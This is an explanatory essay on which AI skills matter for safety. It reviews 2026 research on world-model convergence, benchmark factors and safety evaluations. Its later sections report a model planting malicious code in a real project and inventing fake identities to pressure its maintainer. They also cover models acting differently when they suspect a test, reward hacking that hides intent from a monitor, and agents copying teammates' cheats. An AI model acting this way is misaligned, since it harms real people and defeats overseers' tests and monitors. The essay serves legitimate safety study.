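Two networks may agree on which inputs are neighbours but differ in how they can use the information. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested for both kinds of similarity in networks that predict how a simulated scene will change after an action. The five environments included a maze, a room with a wall, and a rope. The predictors all had the same six-layer design, but each received its images through a different fixed vision network (DINOv2, SigLIP, MAE or ResNet).

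The researchers used the predictor built on the smallest DINOv2 as a reference because it planned well in all five environments. During training, the SigLIP and MAE predictors generally became more similar to it. Early on, this similarity was usually lower than the similarity between the vision networks themselves, so the predictors hadn't simply inherited it from those networks. The ResNet predictor showed no clear convergence. Unlike the other three vision networks, ResNet is not a transformer.

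At least in the maze, predictors could succeed about equally often without having similar representations. ResNet's predictor succeeded there 76% of the time, slightly more often than the predictors built on the three larger DINOv2 models (72–74%), but it was still the least similar to the reference. Lack of skill therefore doesn't explain the difference in the maze, although ResNet's predictor did plan poorly in most of the environments.

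The researchers also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, a technique called *stitching*. They trained only small adapters to translate between the two and then used the combined network to plan. The table gives its success rates in percent.

| First three layers | Last three layers | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90 | 62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76 | 64 |
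| DINOv2 | MAE | 84 | 42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88 | 50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74 | 2 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72 | 0 |

In the maze, every combination worked fairly well, which is better evidence of a shared skill than similar neighbours are. In the wall environment, combinations that began with MAE almost always failed, although the MAE predictor succeeded more than half the time by itself. Its early layers may lack information that the other predictors' later layers need. The adapters make both results harder to interpret, because a trained adapter can do some of the computation itself or fail to learn a translation that exists.

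### When agents must share distinctions

Nayebi proved that, under certain conditions, two agents must end up with equivalent memories. The result extends his argument that an agent can't bet well if it doesn't distinguish situations that call for opposite bets.

We can group an agent's possible histories so that two belong together if they favour the same bets on every test, counting bets close to even as undecided. An agent whose regret approaches zero has to remember which group its history is in. If it remembers nothing else, it has exactly one memory state for each group. Two such agents facing the same tests must therefore have memory states that match one to one.

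The conclusion depends on the agents remembering nothing else, a condition called *minimality*. Without it, one agent might also remember the colour of the walls, which you couldn't work out from the other agent's memory. Real networks often keep information they don't need, such as the tense of a sentence in networks trained only on the past tense.

Even with minimality, the proof allows any relabelling. If three corridors require different bets, one agent could store them as 1, 2 and 3 and another as 20, 1 and 19. Both agents make the same distinctions, but the first corridor's nearest neighbour is the second corridor in one agent's memory and the third in the other's. So the theorem doesn't predict the similarity that Huh and colleagues measured. It also requires both agents to face the same tests, while the claim about convergent skills concerns models trained on different tasks.

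### Seven tasks about one map

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained networks on seven different tasks based on a map of 5,075 real cities. The tasks included finding the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, and whether two lines between cities cross. The networks saw only each city's code number and the answers, never the coordinates.

Networks trained on a single task represented the cities in different ways, and even two networks trained on the same task could differ substantially. Networks trained on two or three tasks were much more alike, even when they had no task in common. Their average CKA score reached about 0.85 in the later layers. Network size can inflate CKA scores, but all of Park's networks had the same design, so size can't explain why the score rose with the number of tasks.

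This is good evidence for Huh and colleagues' argument that the more tasks a model has to do, the fewer representations work for all of them. It doesn't show that similar representations are necessary for skill, because most of the single-task networks were also highly accurate. The seven tasks were also more alike than text and board games are, since a network could solve all of them by working out the same map.

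Networks trained only to judge whether lines cross never learned to do so, but they did learn when they were also trained on any other task. Park suggests that the other task gave them a map they could use.

Park then took a network trained on all seven tasks and added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. If the network used one map for everything, it should have been able to learn the new cities' locations through one task and use them in the others. It improved on every task after learning the cities through angles, but only on distances after learning them through distances.

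The distance task was also harmful in combination with other tasks. Park expected a network that learned the new cities through two tasks to do as well on each test as the better of the two would have done alone. Pairs that included distances usually did worse. With these pairs, a probe trained on the old cities also misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much as it did with pairs that left distances out. A network that had the new cities in its training data from the start represented them as accurately as the others, so their location wasn't the problem.

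Park's explanation is that training on distances stored the new cities in a part of the network that the other tasks didn't use. The experiments don't establish why this happened, but they show that a network can have an excellent map shared across tasks and still fail to add new cities to it. Two models that represent familiar things in the same way may therefore learn new things differently.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

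Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities that would explain this pattern. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a strong common factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. In the same year, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that a single component explained about 80% of the variation in scores on a set of standard benchmarks. But in 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues had found that the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks were better explained by three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

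A common factor could mean that the benchmarks draw on the same skills. It could also appear without any shared skill, just because some models had more computing power. Suppose there are ten benchmarks that test unrelated skills. Each score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, and also varies independently with a standard deviation of 5 points. Across models with 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units of computing power, the correlation between any two benchmarks is

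200 / (200 + 25) ≈ 0.89

where 200 is the variance due to computing power and 25 is the independent variance. A single factor would explain about 90% of the variation in all ten scores, even though no skill helps with any other. Among models with equal computing power, the correlation would be zero.

Ruan and colleagues found that families of models differed mainly in how efficiently they turned computing power into capability, which is compatible with this explanation. Shared data could have a similar effect, because a developer who collects more and better text will usually improve a model's knowledge of many subjects at once.

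To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give models equal computing power, train them to improve one skill, and see which other scores rise. Creus Castanyer and colleagues ran an experiment close to this, in which training on games helped with unfamiliar puzzles but not with competition mathematics. Scores on two benchmarks can therefore rise together across models even when training for one does little for the other.

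These factor analyses also predate reasoning models. Reinforcement learning could strengthen the common factor if its gains transfer to many skills, or weaken it if each developer trains different skills.

A common factor also reflects only differences between models. If every model understood causes equally well, causal understanding would contribute nothing to the factor, however important it was. Leading models can have different strengths, as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did when they had to give others false beliefs.

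### From similar representations to similar skills

Huh and colleagues also found that language models whose representations better matched those of a DINOv2 vision model, judged by their nearest neighbours, scored higher on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on GSM8K's school maths problems. But this could be because larger models, which use more computing power, tend both to match vision models better and to score higher.

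Similar representations are evidence that two models distinguish the same things, which a shared skill may require, but much weaker evidence that they use those distinctions in the same way. For example, two models could both place the secretary's desk near the missing will, while only one keeps track of who saw the victim empty the desk. Editing each model's representation of what the secretary knows would be a better test of whether they share theory of mind.

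## Which skills matter most for safety

None of the four skills is harmful by itself, but a model can't cause some kinds of harm without a particular skill. Four questions help compare the skills: which harms require the skill, whether current models have enough of it, whether developers could withhold it without making a model less useful, and whether it helps people oversee AI systems.

### Theory of mind and deception

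To deceive someone in an unfamiliar situation, a model has to work out what that person already believes and what would persuade them.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked several models to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a piece of data. It gave them access to the real internet and switched off safeguards to see how much they could do. One was Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that Mythos 5 tried to get into the network by adding malicious code to a real software project. It submitted the code and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. One fake user insisted that the code was safe, and another agreed. Mythos 5 signed one report in Danish to seem more convincing to a Danish-speaking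 maintainer, and it edited a fake report after someone challenged it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no resulting harm.

A second fake user helps only if the maintainer treats it as independent support, so these actions suggest theory of mind. But people have written a lot about this kind of fraud, and Mythos 5 could have copied a familiar tactic. Using Danish is somewhat better evidence, because it suited this particular maintainer.

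In simulated tasks, GPT-5 had already given others false beliefs more reliably than people did. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos Preview wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate the company's evidence about the model's safety. The July attack doesn't show that this judgement was wrong, because it involved a later model, which failed to fool the maintainer.

An AI system can mislead people without any theory of mind. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes a system trained with human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it seemed to be holding the ball. Training reinforced whatever looked right to the people giving feedback, and the system didn't need to represent what they believed.

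Manipulation can also be crude. Anthropic describes a case in which the maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected an autonomous agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. An agent can try this knowing little more than that people dislike public criticism. Theory of mind therefore matters most for deception that has to suit a particular person or a new situation.

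### An attack that the model called harmful

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated for the institute whether Mythos 5 carried out the July attack because it mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise.

Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the software has the model periodically summarise its work and continue from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

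With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But the additions didn't make it attack less often. It continued in all 25 runs with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 could therefore draw the right conclusion from the information it had when asked, but didn't reliably use that conclusion when it acted. This resembles the gap between predicting what people will do and acting on the prediction. An instruction changed the model's behaviour far more than facts about the maintainer did.

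One possible reason is that the question prompted the model to think about harm, which it might not have done while working. In the study, the models' reasoning mentioned harm to real people in 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model.

The researchers also found signs of what they call *motivated reasoning*, which favours whichever conclusion lets the model carry on. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution and that attacking the maintainer was the only route left, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise.

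The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models, so poor reasoning ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks and so favoured conclusions that let them finish, but they didn't have the training details they needed to test this. They also knew that the maintainer was real, which may have made it easier for them to notice bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated.

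Mythos 5 wasn't the only model to act against its own answers. Six of the seven models in this comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models. The models were also continuing a plan that Mythos 5 had begun, which may have made attacks more likely. In a separate set of replays by Anthropic, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, and three other models did so in 0–13% (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

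Such severe cases seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. It found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, and no others as severe. But the search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would have missed a model that tried something similar in a closed environment.

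Motivated reasoning may also make such behaviour harder to catch. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, one of Anthropic's monitoring programs would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of those four incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

### Situational awareness and tests

*Situational awareness* is a model's knowledge of what it is, how it was trained and whether it is being tested or used. It is the part of a world model that concerns the AI itself. Ngo and colleagues also include knowing how people will respond to the model's behaviour, and they stress that the model must use this knowledge to choose actions. They expect training to reward situational awareness because it is useful. A model that knows the limits of its knowledge better estimates how likely its answers are to be right, and one that knows its own abilities chooses plans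 it can carry out.

The danger is that a model might behave well only when it suspects a test. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests. It always follows the rules when it suspects a test, but breaks them in 20% of runs when it doesn't. Testers will see it break the rules in only 2% of runs. If it wrongly suspects a test in 1% of real use, it will break the rules in 19.8% of real runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested eight models in 100 simulated security exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it didn't.

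| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

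Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they suspected much more often that someone was testing whether they behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards, it identified the purpose in 45% of cases. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

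In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that its tool results were made up. It may have attacked more readily because it treated the attacks as harmless, but they were still outside its instructions.

A model that breaks rules whenever it thinks a task isn't real would be dangerous if it sometimes mistook real tasks for tests. If it recognises 90% of 1,000 tests and wrongly suspects 1% of a million real tasks, its suspicions will be right 900 times and wrong 10,000 times. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that signs of such suspicion appeared in 0.76% of internal use. They recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when a model states that its surroundings are simulated.

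### Causal understanding and reward

Developers can reward only what they can measure, which is often slightly different from what they want. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward by exploiting this difference, for example by writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer. *Reward tampering* is a more extreme behaviour in which the agent interferes with the reward itself, for example by editing the file that contains its score.

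An agent can find some of these methods by trial and error, as the hide-and-seek agents did when they discovered a flaw in their simulator. But tampering may take a long series of correct commands, which an agent is very unlikely to find by chance. Causal understanding makes such tampering possible because it lets an agent predict how each command would change the system and plan the whole series in advance.

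Current models are good enough at causal reasoning to find unintended methods in software. OpenAI reports that during security tests in 2026 its models exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered other organisations' systems. Thubron writes that the models were trying to get the answers to a benchmark. Causal reasoning is easier in software because a model can often read the code that connects causes to effects and test its guesses immediately. A model that succeeds there may not be as good at predicting, say, the effects of a new economic policy.

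Penalties can encourage an agent to hide reward hacking instead of stopping it. Suppose an honest attempt at an impossible task earns nothing, an unnoticed cheat earns 1 point, and a cheat that overseers notice loses 4 points. If overseers notice half of crude cheats and 5% of subtle ones, a crude cheat loses 1.5 points on average and a subtle one earns 0.75. An agent that can't tell them apart and picks one at random loses about 0.4 points on average, so it does better to be honest, but an agent that knows which cheats overseers are likely to notice does best to cheat subtly.

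Ngo and colleagues call this *situationally aware reward hacking*. A model needs causal understanding to find the cheats, theory of mind to predict what people will notice, and situational awareness to know when they are watching. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment that found an early form of it. Researchers had a monitor read a model's reasoning and made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intention.

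### Learned objectives

Meta-learning lets a model change its behaviour after testing without any change to its weights. Some researchers also worry that training could produce a network with an objective of its own. Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered networks that search for actions that score well by some internal standard in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training favours any standard that leads to good results on the training tasks, even if it isn't the one the developers intended.

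Ngo and colleagues give a simple example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. An agent earned rewards for opening boxes, and each box required a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key made sense. When researchers tested the agent with more keys than boxes, it skilfully collected many keys that it couldn't use.

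Hubinger and colleagues worry most about *deceptive alignment*, in which a network whose objective differs from the training objective performs well during training so that developers won't change its objective, which it plans to pursue later. The network would need to recognize that it was in training, and its objective would have to cover results beyond the current task.

Meta-learning doesn't automatically lead to any of this. A network that learns to predict coin flips adapts to each new coin without having a goal. An agent could also learn the wrong objective while being poor at learning new tasks, as the key-collecting agent may have been. Meta-learning could still contribute, because training that rewards flexible behaviour may favour general search over fixed rules, and search needs some standard for comparing options. There is more direct evidence for the simpler risk that models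 pick up bad behaviour from what they read during a task.

### Cheating copied from teammates

Vaid ran 17 experiments on whether AI agents copy one another's cheating. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. Vaid instructed the agents not to write special code for the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the expected wrong answer.

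The table shows how often agents cheated in different situations across several experiments, all with GPT-5.6 Luna. In many of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which a program had marked as accepted or rejected.

| Situation | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Saw only honest work by teammates | 4% |
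| Saw a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Saw that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| Saw a cheat after an AI reviewer had checked it, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

Vaid offers two explanations. Acceptance may act as permission, or the teammate's code may show agents a method that works. The second row supports the first explanation, because those agents saw no example of cheating. They already had the skill, and a sentence about how acceptance worked led many of them to use it. But permission can't explain why a third of agents still cheated after a reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat. In another experiment, showing agents a working cheat without saying whose it was raised cheating from 4 of 60 agents to 12 of 60, which suggests that seeing a method also has some effect.

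Every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing a cheat that had been accepted, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Opus 5.5 correctly identified the problem each time, so the difference probably comes from how it used its skills.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. But on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

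The same ability to learn from context can also reduce cheating. In teams with one cheater whose work had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one honest teammate posted a warning, and 2 did after two warnings. Warnings were much less effective when the record showed the cheat as accepted. In a separate comparison where agents saw a warning, 82% cheated when the cheat was shown as accepted and 20% when it had no label.

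These experiments show that testing an agent alone can badly underestimate how often it will cheat in a team. They are weaker evidence about meta-learning, because most agents were copying a simple trick or responding to apparent permission, not learning a new skill. The experiments also used only programming problems with one faulty test.

### What overseers could gain

The skills that make harm possible could also make models easier to supervise. Richens and colleagues' method for working out an agent's world model from its choices might let an overseer check a plan before the agent carries it out. For example, if a warehouse robot proposed a route, the overseer could simulate it many times in the robot's extracted world model and count the collisions. Collisions in the simulation would mean the robot had the information it needed to recognize the danger. If the simulation produced none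 on a route that people know to be dangerous, the robot's world model would be wrong. These problems need different solutions, and watching the robot crash wouldn't show which one it had.

Small errors add up over a long plan. If each of a route's 20 steps is estimated to be 99% safe, give or take one percentage point, the chance of completing the route safely could be anywhere from 67% to 100%. Extraction is also least reliable for rare events, which include most serious accidents.

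The method also depends on knowing what the agent is trying to do. Richens and colleagues compare it with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goal from its choices and a world model, whereas their method infers the world model from the agent's choices and goal. If a robot is secretly pursuing another goal, its choices could lead the overseer to the wrong world model. A robot with enough situational awareness might also recognise the unusual bets as an inspection and choose differently. The proof rules this out by assuming that the agent is competent at the goals it receives, which an overseer can't assume.

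Developers could instead limit an agent to immediate goals, so it has less reason to make long and dangerous plans. But they would then lose the guarantee that its choices reveal a world model.

Another proposal is to build predictors without goals. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without acting in the world. It would keep the benefits of a world model and causal understanding without creating an agent that might misuse them. People could still misuse its answers, or build an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and then carrying out that action.

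Such a system is useful for oversight only if it reports what it believes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training an AI system to report its beliefs, even about things its developers can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what training can guarantee.

Suppose a model monitors a safe with a camera and a weight sensor, and people grade its answers by looking at the camera picture. Because the picture is accurate throughout training, an honest model and a model that predicts what people will conclude from the picture give the same answers and get the same reward. Later, a thief empties the safe and puts a photograph of its contents in front of the camera. Both models can tell from the weight sensor that the safe is empty. The honest model reports this, while the other answers that nothing is missing,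 because people looking at the picture would believe that.

Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about a system's behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. They consider systems that perform as well as possible after any change to their environment, and training strategies that do not favour one such system over another. They point out that the result also applies to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI.

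The theorem shows only that good behaviour in training can't rule out the dishonest model, not that training will produce it. The theorem doesn't cover methods that also examine the network's internal activations, but a probe that reads those activations would face a similar difficulty. A probe trained on cases where people know the truth might learn to detect what a person would believe instead of what the model represents as true, because the two are the same in all those cases.

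Training might also favour honesty for another reason, such as simplicity. The dishonest model seems more complicated, because it has to predict people's conclusions as well as keep track of the safe. But a model trained on human text has already learned a great deal about what people conclude from what they see. Better theory of mind could therefore make training more likely to produce a dishonest model.

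### Withholding a skill

Most of the four skills are too useful and too closely connected to ordinary abilities for developers to prevent harm by keeping them out of a model. A model needs theory of mind to notice that a user has misunderstood something, and causal understanding to find the cause of a software fault. The mechanism that tracks characters' beliefs in Llama-3-70B also matches people and containers with drinks, so disabling it would probably damage the model's ability to follow any story.

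Situational awareness may be easier to reduce, because part of it is knowledge of specific facts. A model can write good code without having read about particular safety tests, so developers could leave descriptions of those tests out of its training data. The model could still notice clues that it is being tested, such as a website that behaves strangely.

Developers can also limit what a model remembers. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared. But clearing a model's memory can also lower its performance. GPT-6 Astra scored lower on ARC-AGI-3 without its earlier reasoning.

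The table compares the skills on all four questions.

| Skill | Harm that requires it | Do current models have enough? | Could developers withhold it? | How it helps overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | Deception suited to a particular person | For some kinds of deception | Not without making models worse at understanding users | A monitor can work out whom another model is misleading |
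| World model, including situational awareness | Behaving well only during tests | Often, but models also mistake real situations for tests | Only some facts about tests | Overseers can check plans in advance |
| Causal understanding | Working out new ways to tamper with reward | In software, while the evidence elsewhere is mixed | Not without making models worse at science and programming | A model can help to find out why a system failed |
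| Meta-learning | Learning harmful behaviour after testing | Yes, at least for simple cheats | Partly, by limiting memory | Models can respond to warnings and corrections |

### Skills, combinations and goals

Situational awareness is arguably the most important skill to watch, because it can make tests of all the others unreliable. But more of it could sometimes help. Mythos 5 often treated a real person as part of a simulation, and a more accurate view of its situation might have stopped some of its attacks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses a different list of dangerous skills: opaque reasoning, keeping secrets, and careful and decisive action. Keeping a secret from somebody takes both theory of mind and situational awareness, so the items on this list don't correspond one-to-one with the four skills.

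Many harms need several skills at once, so ranking single skills is less useful. Suppose a deception works only if a model correctly predicts what a person believes, knows whether anyone is watching and finds a workable plan. If the model succeeds at each of these 90% of the time, independently of the others, the deception works 73% of the time. If its success rate at one of them drops to 10%, the deception works about 8% of the time. The most important skill to monitor is then the one that models currently lack, and that may be a different skill in a few years.

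In the security exercises, GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mainly because of practical obstacles. Two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, tried in 7% and 32% of runs, respectively. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that greater capability may partly explain this rise, but the comparison is uncertain because GPT-6 Astra believed its surroundings were fake.

Others argue that goals matter more than skills. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that uses a world model to predict the results of its plans and a separate system to judge how good those results are. If the judgements are wrong, improving the world model can make the agent more dangerous, because it then pursues the wrong goal more competently. The same improvement would make an agent with the right goal safer. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* makes a related point about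 Mythos Preview, which Anthropic called both its best-aligned model and probably its greatest alignment risk so far. Anthropic compares it to an expert mountain guide, who is skilled enough to lead clients to more dangerous places.

There is also evidence that skilled models often don't use their skills for harm. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed cases of sabotage. This is reassuring for that task, but a model that recognised the test might have behaved better than usual.

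For current models, though, "goals" may be too strong a word. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably trying to complete its assigned task, and nothing in their account requires a secret long-term aim. One sentence about acceptance changed the behaviour of many of Vaid's agents, which a stable goal wouldn't easily explain. These models seem to differ more in narrower tendencies, such as how readily they break a rule to finish a task.

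Developers therefore need to measure both skills and tendencies. Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, although their skills are probably similar. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attacked in any run, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because of practical obstacles, which a more skilled model might overcome.
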